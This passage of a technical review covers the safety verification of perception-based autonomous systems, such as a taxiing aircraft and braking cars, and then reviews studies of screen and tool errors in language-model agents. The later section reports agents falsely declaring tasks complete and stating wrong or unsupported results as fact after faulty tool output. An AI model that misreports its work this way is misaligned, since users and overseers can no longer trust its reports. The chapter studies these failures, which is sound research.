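The chapter also runs the calculation in reverse, from required compliance to required recall. The target probability of stopping for a pedestrian is 89% at a distance of 1 unit and lower at greater distances. By sampling many matrices, the chapter finds that this probability is at least 1.58 × recall − 0.622 for the car in the example. To meet the target at 1 unit, the detector needs a recall of about 96%, far above PointPillars' 63%. A team that builds detectors can test for that recall without knowing how the controller works.

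These probabilities aren't forecasts for real self-driving cars. The model car has one sensor and reacts to each observation separately, whereas real cars combine several sensors and track objects over time. Once a real car has detected a pedestrian, missing them in one later scan doesn't have to change its plan.

### An aircraft that can correct its own errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The controller uses these estimates to steer left, steer right or go straight. The aircraft breaks a rule if it exceeds the limit on either the distance or the angle.

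The researchers replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices because calculating the network's response to every possible image would be impractical. They built the matrices from the network's results on 11,108 images, dividing the distance into five ranges and the angle into three. They then combined the matrices with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement, which produced a chain whose size doesn't depend on the size of the neural network.

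The network makes many errors. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead misreads its heading on about a third of first frames. If every misreading broke a rule and the error rate stayed at a third, only (2/3)^3, or 30%, of aircraft would still comply after three steps. Combining the published matrices with the controller gives a very different result:

| Steps taken | Probability of having exceeded a limit |
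|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98% |
| 3 | 1.65% |

At the first step, a misreading can make the aircraft turn when it should go straight. But one wrong turn from the centreline isn't enough to exceed either limit, so the probability of a violation is zero despite the high error rate.

After a wrong turn, the aircraft is at an angle to the centreline. If the network reads the new heading correctly, the controller steers back and the first error has no lasting effect. If the network misreads it in a way that makes the controller turn further in the same direction, the aircraft exceeds the limit on the angle. This requires two particular errors in a row, so the probability of exceeding the limit after two steps is only about a thirtieth of the error rate on the first frame.

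The third step adds about 0.67 percentage points. Most of this probably comes from aircraft that read the first frame correctly and then make the same two errors one step later. Two thirds of aircraft read the first heading correctly, and two thirds of 0.98% is about 0.65%.

This is masking by feedback. The agent observes the result of its action, and a correct observation lets it undo the effect of an earlier error. It works here because the early errors are reversible and the aircraft gets a new image before it reaches a limit. An improper refund, by contrast, is a violation as soon as the agent pays it.

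The aircraft example also shows that c depends on the aircraft's position as well as on the perception system. When the aircraft is on the centreline, c is zero for every misreading, but when it is at an angle to the centreline, c is above zero for some misreadings. How often it is at an angle depends on its earlier errors. An engineer who measured violations only on first frames would conclude that misreadings are harmless.

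### A run-time guard

Pasareanu and colleagues also tested a guard, a check that decides during operation whether to trust the network's estimate for an image. They derived it by analysing the network itself, so it doesn't need to know the aircraft's true position. Of the images in the dataset, 82.1% pass. The network is more accurate on these images than on the full set, so the researchers built new confusion matrices from them and repeated the analysis. The probability of a violation falls by more than half:

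| Steps taken | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| 3 | 1.65% | 0.73% |

However, the guard rejects 17.9% of images. If rejections were independent, about 98% of runs with 20 images would contain at least one. The aircraft therefore needs a safe way to respond to a rejection, such as taking another image or stopping. If it took another image each time, it would get three rejections in a row at about 0.6% of its decisions. That figure would be much higher if the cause of the first rejection, such as poor light, persisted. Stopping doesn't break either limit, but stopping too often will prevent the aircraft from reaching the runway.

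### Uncertainty in the matrix

The calculations so far treat the entries of the confusion matrix as exact, but these entries are estimates from a limited number of images. For example, YOLOv3 detected 31 of 152 pedestrians, a recall of 20% with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15% to 27%. The uncertainty is greatest for rare states, which can also be the most important. An aircraft spends little time close to a limit, so a dataset from ordinary operation may contain few images taken there.

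Pasareanu and colleagues carried this uncertainty through to the final result with a tool called FACT, which takes the counts behind the matrix and returns a confidence interval for the probability of a violation instead of a single number. FACT treats the uncertain entries as unknowns and derives an algebraic expression for the probability. That expression becomes very large as the number of steps increases, and with a two-hour limit the analysis didn't get beyond a horizon setting of N = 4. Ordinary model checking, which uses one number for each entry, can cover much longer runs. Watson and colleagues analysed the same aircraft system over stretches of 20 steps.

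A confidence interval accounts only for the limited number of images. It can't correct for images that differ from those the aircraft will encounter, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that the model is right.

### What the method assumes

All of these results assume that the test data are representative, meaning that for each true state, the images resemble those the agent will see in that state. Even a large dataset can fail this assumption if it comes from different roads, cameras or weather. The assumption is especially doubtful when the agent's own errors take it to unusual places with few test images, such as the edge of a taxiway.

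These calculations also assume that conditions stay fixed throughout the run, so that one matrix is enough. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A matrix built from all the images gives average error rates, which may not match those of any actual run. Engineers can use separate matrices for different conditions, or models in which each probability is an interval.

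The third assumption is that the probability of a perception error depends on the present state of the chain but not on whether the previous observation was wrong. This is often unrealistic, because two images taken a moment apart look almost the same. A shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause an error in the next.

This assumption probably makes the estimated risk for the aircraft too low. The probability of a violation is small because a misreading is usually followed by a correct reading, but a lasting cause of error would make two wrong turns in a row more likely.

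The assumption has the opposite effect for the car that has to brake at every step. With fresh errors, the car must avoid a harmful misreading ten times in a row, and it stops for the pedestrian in 9% of runs. If the first observation instead repeated throughout the run, the car would observe a pedestrian every time in 10/15 of runs and stop in all of them, for a compliance rate of 67%. The average error rate would be the same in both cases, so engineers can't tell from the confusion matrix alone whether repeated errors would raise or lower compliance. They also need to know whether the agent has to be right at every step or only has to recover before it reaches a limit.

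## Guarantees when error rates are uncertain or conditions change

When error rates come from a small sample of test images, engineers can give each probability in the Markov chain a range instead of a single value. For foreseeable changes in conditions, such as nightfall, they can build a separate perception model for each condition. An agent can also estimate during a run how much its uncertainty about its surroundings threatens the task, and look again if the risk is too high.

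### Interval models

In an interval Markov chain, each transition has a lowest and a highest possible probability. The model checker works backwards from the end of the run, as before, but at every state it uses the allowed probabilities that make a violation most likely:

V_k(s) = the largest sum of Pr(s, s′) × V_(k−1)(s′) that the intervals allow

Subtracting the result from 1 gives a lower bound on the compliance rate. Using the smallest sum instead gives an upper bound.

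The car that approaches a pedestrian at speed 10 shows how much one interval can matter. It has to brake nine times, with a probability of 80% each time, and then stop, with a probability of 67%. The table widens one of these probabilities at a time:

| Probability of braking at each step | Probability of stopping at the end | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 62% to 72% | 8.3% to 9.6% |
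| 75% to 85% | 67% | 5.0% to 15.4% |
| 70% to 90% | 67% | 2.7% to 25.8% |

An uncertainty of five percentage points either way barely changes the lower bound when it applies to the last step, but it nearly halves the bound when it applies to braking, because the car relies on the braking probability nine times. Engineers should therefore collect any additional test images for the braking steps.

Bounds also tend to loosen as runs get longer. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this problem for methods that bound the size of perception errors, and reduces it by using different bounds for different system states.

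### Building intervals from data

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build intervals for a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They use three steps:

1. Divide the possible distances to the obstacle into bins.
2. In each bin, count how often the detector finds the obstacle, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the detection probability. This type of interval contains the true value at least as often as its confidence level promises.
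3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data by logistic regression, and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

For example, if the detector finds the obstacle in 80 of the 100 images in a bin, the 95% confidence interval is 71% to 87%. If the curve changes by six percentage points within that bin, the final interval is 65% to 93%.

The third step is necessary because the confidence interval covers only the average for the bin. One of the study's detectors is synthetic, with a known detection probability of 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A bin that runs from 30 to 40 metres has an average of about 50%, and with enough images its confidence interval would exclude the true values at both ends. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider.

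Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting model is "conservative with high probability", where conservative means that the calculated lower bound is no higher than the true compliance rate. The "high probability" refers to the collection of the data. At 95% confidence, if many teams collected new data and repeated the whole procedure, at least 95% of them would calculate a range that contains the true compliance rate. This doesn't mean that the car complies in 95% of runs. To reach 95% confidence with ten bins, engineers need a 99.5% confidence interval for each bin, because the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true value is then at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. The proof assumes that the third step widens the intervals enough, which the researchers found to be largely true in their tests but did not prove.

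### The braking tests

In both tests, the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and must stay more than 5 metres away from it. The controller has no memory, so it doesn't brake at any step where the detector misses the obstacle.

With the synthetic detector, the calculated range contained the true compliance rate at every bin width. Without the third step, it did only for very narrow bins. The ranges were quite wide for wide bins. They still contained the true rate when the researchers applied only 70% of the widening, so the method widened them more than necessary in this case.

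The other test used YOLO11, a neural network that recognises objects in images, in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers drove towards a parked red Toyota Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave them 181,000 data points for building the intervals. They then ran the braking system 500 times and the car crashed in 330 runs, so the compliance rate was 34% (95% confidence interval 30% to 38%). The range from the full method contained this whole interval at every bin width. The range from a model with a single detection rate per bin, as in the 2023 work by Badithela and colleagues, never contained the true rate.

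### Two kinds of shift

The CARLA data came from a car driving at a steady 6 m/s, but the researchers used them to predict the behaviour of a car braking from 20 m/s. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calls this kind of change control-based shift. A new way of driving changes how often the car is in each state, but not the probability of each observation in a given state, so error rates measured separately for each state remain valid.

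Measures that depend on how often each state occurs can change even when the detector doesn't. Suppose a detector reports 98% of green lights as green, but also 2% of red ones. If half of the lights are green, 98% of its "green" reports are correct. If only one light in ten is green, 84% are correct.

Deployment shift changes the error rates within each state, for example when fog makes a pedestrian at 20 metres harder to see. A guarantee based on error-rate intervals still holds only if the new rates stay inside those intervals. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee allows the rates to vary within the intervals from one step to the next.

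*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* presents a method that uses data from the new environment to calculate the probability that it fits the old intervals. Suppose that probability is 90%, and the model checker finds a compliance rate of at least 95% for any system within the intervals. The overall probability of compliance is then at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. In tests that included a simulated car climbing a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones.

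### One perception model per condition

The taxiing aircraft's network, TaxiNet, is much less accurate in the dark, so Watson and colleagues built a separate confusion matrix and Markov chain for each lighting condition. They define a scenario as one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, 20 for the aircraft. For each scenario, they calculate the probability of a violation from each starting state and the probability that an aircraft that has complied so far ends in each state. They can then analyse a sequence of scenarios by combining these results, without rebuilding the model.

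The table gives the highest probability of a violation over two scenarios if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead:

| Lighting | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model from all images | 30.7% |

The pooled model overestimates the risk tenfold in constant bright light and greatly underestimates it in constant darkness. The risk is also higher when darkness comes before bright light than after it, probably because darkness leaves the aircraft away from the centreline when the bright scenario begins.

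Engineers often can't predict the order of conditions, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any order. They look for a set of starting distributions, meaning ways of dividing the probability among the starting states, with two properties:

- From any distribution in the set, the probability of a violation during any one scenario is at most ε.
- After any scenario, the runs that have complied so far again have a distribution in the set.

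The basic proof rule joins two scenarios. If the first has a violation probability of at most ε₁ and leaves the compliant runs in a distribution for which the second has a bound of ε₂, the probability of a violation in either is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). Applying this rule repeatedly gives a bound for k repetitions of one scenario, and also for any sequence of k scenarios in any order:

probability of a violation ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

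This resembles the series model but doesn't assume that violations in different scenarios are independent, because ε bounds each scenario's hazard rate given compliance so far.

A small example in the paper has two safe states. A scenario leads to a violation with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. The set of possible starting distributions includes every distribution that gives neither state more than 70% probability. The paper puts ε at 0.15, but the correct value is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17. After five scenarios, the bound is 1 − 0.83^5, or 61%, while the exact probability from the worst starting distribution is about 57%. The bound is higher because it assumes that every scenario starts from the worst distribution in the set, although the system moves away from that distribution after the first scenario.

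For the aircraft, ε is 0.01 if every scenario is bright, so the probability of a violation in ten scenarios, or 200 steps, is at most 9.6%. If each scenario can be bright or dark, ε is 0.306 and the bound for ten scenarios is 97%, which has little practical use. The bound for two scenarios is 52%, lower than the 55.1% in the table, because it excludes some starting distributions that the table allows.

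Watson and colleagues also modelled a small racing car that navigates by laser scans, treating each type of track segment as a scenario. The car never broke a rule on straight segments if it started from a suitable position, so ε is 0 for a straight track of any length. Adding right turns raises ε to 0.13, and adding left turns as well raises it to 0.74. Developers can conclude that left turns need work, but the absolute numbers are less meaningful because the models are highly simplified. The analysis also assumes that the car always knows which type of segment it is on.

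### Looking again when labels are doubtful

An agent may be able to reduce its uncertainty during a run. Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020), in *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, developed a planner for a robot that doesn't know for certain which places contain obstacles, doors or keys. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works. The robot keeps a probability for each label on its map and updates it with each observation. It then plans as if the most probable map were correct, and calculates the risk of doing so:

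risk = |probability of success on the most probable map − average probability of success over all possible maps|

The average gives more weight to more probable maps. Suppose a planned route crosses two places that the robot estimates are free with independent probabilities of 90% and 80%. If the robot moves reliably, the plan always succeeds on the most probable map, where both places are free. The average probability of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the risk is 28 percentage points. If the threshold is 10 points, the robot looks for more information before it proceeds. If that raises both probabilities to 98%, the risk falls to about 4 points and the robot can follow the route.

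A place either contains an obstacle or it doesn't, so if it is 90% likely to be clear, the chance of crossing it safely three times is also 90%. It would be 73% (0.9^3) if the risk were independent at each crossing. The planner therefore has to consider whole maps. The number of possible maps doubles with every uncertain label, so the planner uses a random sample. A standard inequality guarantees that 185 samples give an average within 10 percentage points of the true average with 95% probability. In one of the tests, the estimate settled after about 20 samples.

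When the risk is too high, the robot searches for a short sequence of actions that should reveal more about the facts that matter at this stage of the task and let it return to where it was without affecting its progress. In a simulated world of 64 places, where the robot had to reach a target and avoid obstacles, it never succeeded when it used only its latest observation. It succeeded in 84% of runs when it updated its map and replanned at every step, and looking again when the risk was high raised this to 92%.

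### A bound from the number of queries

*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) uses a simpler approach, in which the agent waits when it is uncertain. A vision model gives each statement, such as "the traffic light is green", a confidence score. The controller treats the statement as true if the score is above 0.45 and as false if it is below 0.2. Between these thresholds, it waits and takes another image. In one demonstration, the model mistook a red light for a green one with a score of 0.4, so the controller waited instead of crossing the road.

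On a set of driving images, 98.3% of the "true" verdicts and 97.5% of the "false" ones were correct. The researchers used a model checker to prove that the controller never crosses on red if all of its verdicts are correct. The compliance rate is therefore at least the probability that every verdict in a run is correct. If a run contains at most N verdicts, the bound is

compliance rate ≥ 0.975^N

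This gives a guarantee of 88% for the five verdicts in the demonstration, but less than 50% for 28 verdicts. The true rate may be much higher, because the calculation ignores masking. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the guarantee for five verdicts drops slightly, to 87.5%.

The 97.5% is a share of verdicts, so like the share of correct "green" reports in the earlier example, it depends on the mix of situations as well as the vision model. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use. If red lights are more common at the agent's crossing than in the test images, the bound may be wrong even though the vision model hasn't changed.

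Conformal prediction, another way to handle uncertain labels, has a similar weakness. It gives each object a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to plan robot routes that achieve a chosen success rate without a model of the sensor. But Scarbro and Mangal point out that a change in the agent's control policy can invalidate such guarantees unless the method corrects for it.

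### Missing conditions and persistent errors

None of these methods can guarantee anything about conditions missing from the data. The bound for any order of bright and dark scenarios doesn't cover fog. It doesn't strictly cover dusk either, because Watson and colleagues assume a fixed list of separate conditions and leave gradual changes to future work. The bound also ignores sampling error, because each entry in their matrices is a single estimate. Engineers could replace these estimates with intervals for each condition, but each interval would be based on fewer images, which would make the bounds looser.

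The methods also don't cover errors that persist from one frame to the next. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in half of all frames at a certain distance. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 0.1%. Widening the interval for the miss rate to between 45% and 55% raises the worst case only to about 0.25%. But if the misses come from glare that lasts for the whole approach, the probability of ten in a row is 50%. The interval would have to extend to 93% to include this case.

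Persistent errors also make the confidence intervals too narrow, because treating neighbouring frames as independent overstates how much information they contain. The 181,000 data points in the CARLA study came from only 500 approaches, or about 360 per approach. The ranges in that study still contained the true compliance rate, perhaps because the third step widened them.

Looking again can even do harm if an error persists. A robot that starts undecided about whether a place is free and has a 90% accurate sensor will be 90% sure that it is free after one "free" reading and 99.9% sure after three. If the same shadow caused all three readings, the last two add no information, and the robot should still be only 90% sure. Moving to a different viewpoint could help only if it removes the cause of the error.

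*The missing link* (2021) develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving. It addresses the problem that dangerous situations often depend on a sequence of misperceptions, while engineers test the detector one frame at a time. For example, a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position can miscalculate its speed and turn left in front of it. The paper requires engineers to state how the probability of each dangerous sequence depends on the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. They need recordings of consecutive frames to check that relationship, because a confusion matrix doesn't preserve the order of the errors.

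## Misread screens and failed tools in language-model agents

Engineers can measure the error rate of a car's detector on labelled images, but most of the evidence on language-model agents comes from researchers who classified failed runs or deliberately broke the agents' tools. The studies in this section measured failed tasks, wrong steps, wrong answers or misleading replies, but none counted broken rules. In the formula for v, their results provide evidence about m, the probability of a misreading, but little about c, the probability that a misreading leads to a forbidden act.

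### Four kinds of screen error

An agent that works through a screen can go wrong in four ways:

- It misunderstands the visible state, for example by taking a closed menu for an open one.
- It misses a hidden option, such as a command inside a menu that it hasn't opened.
- It chooses the wrong target, such as the refund button for a different order.
- It chooses the right target but clicks the wrong place, often only a few pixels away.

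The first kind is always a perception error, and the others can lead to one. An agent that doesn't find a hidden command may conclude that the program lacks it, and an agent that clicks in the wrong place may assume the click worked. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, describe an agent that had to play a video stream. It opened the correct window, misclicked the Play button and wrongly assumed it had finished.

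Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, on three sets of computer tasks and had a language model label the errors. Unlike the list above, their categories don't include a separate one for a wrong target. They count it either as a misread screen or as a "cognitive failure", meaning the agent misunderstood the task or the next step. One task can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

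The table shows their results on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. In the second and third columns, the agent also received images from earlier recorded runs as examples.

| | No examples | Full screenshots | Selected, cropped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task or next step | 82.6% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| Misunderstood the visible screen | 73.1% | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| Missed a hidden option | 67.1% | 78.8% | 52.5% |
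| Clicked the wrong place | 27.5% | 36.1% | 22.5% |
| Completed the task | 18.3% | 20.4% | 27.2% |

Without examples, the average task had about 2.5 of the four types of error, so an agent that read the screen correctly could still fail for another reason. This may explain why the cropped images more than halved the share of tasks with a misread screen but raised the success rate by only nine percentage points.

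These are shares of whole tasks, so they can't serve as error rates per step. OSWorld runs could last up to 50 steps. If every run took 50 steps and misreadings were independent, a misreading rate of 2.6% per step would cause at least one misreading in 73.1% of tasks. Shorter runs would imply a higher rate per step.

The mix of errors also depends on the software. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, the agent clicked the wrong place in 70% of tasks but missed a hidden option in only 8%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of web pages, which show most controls directly but pack many small ones together. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on stored screenshots, the most common error was misunderstanding the visible screen, at 45.1%.

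### Where screen errors concentrate

Agents also make more errors on some screens of a program than on others. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) grouped screens that serve the same purpose, such as all the pages where a user can buy an item. It tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on three mobile apps and three websites, and checked whether each step was correct. On average, 20% of the groups accounted for 60.4% of the failed steps, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 36% to 76%.

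This concentration is partly due to agents visiting some screens more often than others. In the three apps and sites for which Zhang and colleagues give figures, the most visited quarter of the groups accounted for about half of all steps. But success rates also differed greatly between screens, so an engineer should measure the refund agent's misreading rate on the screen that shows the risk level.

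The form of the observation matters too. Many programs provide an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and other elements on a page. Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EntWorld*, compared screenshots and accessibility trees on tasks in six business systems, such as customer databases and IT asset registers. They used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a 2025 model, and a version of it that they had trained for this kind of work:

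| What the agent received | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Accessibility tree only | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Both | 22.3% | 53.7% |

The percentages are task success rates, so they include failures unrelated to perception. With both sources, the trained model did much better, but the original model did slightly worse than with the tree alone. A second source seems to help only if the model can combine the two.

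Mo and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent working in a customer database could have answered the question after its fifth action. It misread the page and kept going, then overlooked the key information again on the last page and gave a wrong answer. Such a run fails the task but breaks no rule if the agent only reads records.

### Targeting errors and recovery

Some screen errors do no lasting harm. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 and 2026 on materials-science software, including programs for analysing X-ray and electron microscope data. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 25% of the tasks that required operating a program through its screen.

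The researchers inspected runs by one of the models, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8. In about 30% of the screen-based runs, the agent made at least one targeting error, meaning it chose the wrong target or placed a click badly. It corrected itself in half of these runs and never recovered in the other half, which made up about 15% of all inspected runs. In one of the unrecovered runs, the agent was supposed to arrange two spectra for comparison but repeatedly clicked icons that looked similar to the right one. Each click opened another data window, and by step 40 it had opened 19.

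These figures measure task recovery. An agent can close an unwanted window, but it can't undo the violation if a wrong click issues an improper refund.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often agents wrongly declared a task complete. Among the runs that an agent ended by reporting success, the average share with unmet requirements was 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for GPT-5.4 and 79% for Qwen3-VL-235B. These figures measure false beliefs fairly directly, although some of these agents may have misunderstood the task instead of the screen. In one clear case of misreading, Doubao-seed-1-8 had to import a file and display it as a stacked graph. The "Display Modes" tab is highlighted by default, but the agent took the highlighting as evidence that it had finished and stopped after six steps without importing any data.

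A model can also perceive a screen accurately but misinterpret it. JADE, a program for analysing X-ray data, opens with a file window that accepts only reference patterns. An agent that tries to load its own data there gets stuck. When the researchers removed the instructions that explained such features, Doubao-seed-1-8's success rate in JADE fell from 25% to 5%.

### Faults in the observation tools

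Even a model that reads every screenshot perfectly can form a false belief if the software around it supplies wrong information. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source agents that operate screens, in their versions of January 1, 2026. They confirmed 335 failures in the layer of tools between the model and the screen:

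| Where the fault arose | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | 26.3% |
| Preparing and choosing the next action | 104 | 31.0% |
| Carrying out the action | 82 | 24.5% |
| Reporting the result | 61 | 18.2% |

One desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, has a tool that always reports a screen size of 1920 × 1080 pixels. Suppose the real screen measures 2560 × 1440. An agent trying to click the centre would calculate (960, 540), but the real centre is at (1280, 720). The click would land too far up and to the left, even if the agent had identified the target correctly.

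UI-TARS-desktop failed to send a WhatsApp message because its own status window, a small transparent window on top of the desktop, covered the send button. The agent could see the button through the window, but its click went to the window instead. Another agent, SeeAct, could observe only the part of a page that was on screen. It repeatedly concluded that a table column was missing, although it could have scrolled sideways to reach it.

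An agent can mistake an outdated screen for the current one when a tool reports success too early. The agent software cua reports that a key press has succeeded before the operating system has finished updating the screen, so the next screenshot can still show the state before the key press. The agent may then repeat an action that has already worked. If the action is a payment, repeating it could break a rule against paying twice.

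In 119 of the 335 cases, or 36%, the software behaved wrongly without stopping or signalling an error. These numbers count defects in code, so they don't measure how often a run encounters one. The researchers first confirmed 99 failures from users' reports and then searched the other agents for the same mistakes, so the counts favor defects that many agents share. They recorded effects such as wrong results and wasted steps, but did not check whether runs broke any rules.

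Many of these defects cause persistent errors. For example, a wrong screen size stays wrong at every step. Taking another screenshot wouldn't help, and a better language model might not detect the problem.

### Loud and silent tool faults

Software tool failures also differ in whether an agent can notice them. A loud failure returns an error message, such as "permission denied" or "too many requests". A silent failure returns a plausible result instead, such as an old copy of a record, half of the rows in a table, or an empty list with a code that means success. If the refund agent's lookup tool fails loudly, the agent at least knows that it hasn't seen the customer's risk level, but it gets no such warning from an outdated record.

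Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how agents respond to both kinds of fault. They gave four agents access to real files, databases and a local web server, and set them 30 tasks, such as adding up the revenue in a table. Each task required two to seven tool calls. In each faulted run, they set one specific call to fail. Some faults had a 50% chance of disappearing when the agent tried again, while others persisted. Every task had another route to the right answer.

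The study covers 2,100 faulted runs. A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one and put it in one of three categories. "Correct" includes answers the agent found another way. "Fabricated" means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. "Honest failure" means the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
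|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

"Fabricated" is a broad term here, because many of these agents didn't make anything up. In one run, a tool returned only half of a table's rows, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750. In perception-error terms, the agent reasoned correctly from a false observation.

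The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ended with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
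| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabricated answers as any other fault. The rate of 38.3% across all 324 runs probably understates the danger, because only 223 of them contained degraded data. Of the others, 17 never reached the faulty call, and in 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return. If all of the fabricated answers came from the 223 runs with degraded data, the rate among those runs was about 56%.

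### Acceptance on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues found a pattern they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them. This differs from fabricating an answer after many failed attempts, when the agent is running out of steps. In 554 (91%) of the 609 runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of these 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer.

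In the same study, agents that repeated a visibly failed call at least three times fabricated 7.0% of their answers, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because partial data, the most deceptive fault, never produce a visible failure, so all the runs with that fault fall into the group with few repetitions.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers kept the tasks and the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned:

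| Reply from the tool | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The explicit refusal more than halved the rate of fabricated answers and led to more correct ones, presumably because it prompted agents to look for another way to find the answer. For DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so this model often gave false answers even when the tool returned a clear message that the data were unavailable.

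Further testing supports this explanation. When the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning, the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and the rate with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers hardly changed. Reasoning apparently gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

In the other test, the researchers told the agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that they hadn't obtained from a tool. This reduced fabrication after "permission denied" from 15% to 6%. It didn't reduce fabrication with partial data (38% without the instruction and 40% with it). An agent can't report missing data if it doesn't know that any are missing. A second model that monitored the agents also helped least with partial data.

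The experiment measured whether answers were correct, and its tasks had no behavioural rules to break, but the three categories still matter for compliance. An agent that fails honestly would usually comply with a rule against improper refunds, because it would have no basis for paying. An agent that answers confidently from half of a customer's record could pay a refund that the rule forbids.

### Why other fault tests look less alarming

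Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, also injected faults but found much higher success rates. The tests used two 2024 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. They measured task success by checking the final state of the simulated system, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. In total there were 1,280 runs, of which 320 compared different types of fault:

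| Faults in the test | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% |
| Partial data only | 97.50% |
| Mixed | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits, which block an agent that sends too many requests, harm performance the most. But each row represents only 80 runs, and the best and worst results differ by four successes (79 and 75), which could easily be chance.

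Partial data did little harm in Gupta's test but were the most harmful fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study. This is probably partly because many of Gupta's runs contained no fault. The benchmark gave each tool call a 17.5% chance of failing, and the average task took about four calls, so about 44% of runs would have no faults. Kaynar and colleagues aimed the fault at a chosen call in every task, and it occurred in 94% of runs. Their results are therefore closer to the probability of a wrong answer given a fault, while Gupta's also depend on how common faults are.

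Gupta also compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). These counts include only faults with an explicit error message, so they don't measure how well either design handles silent faults.

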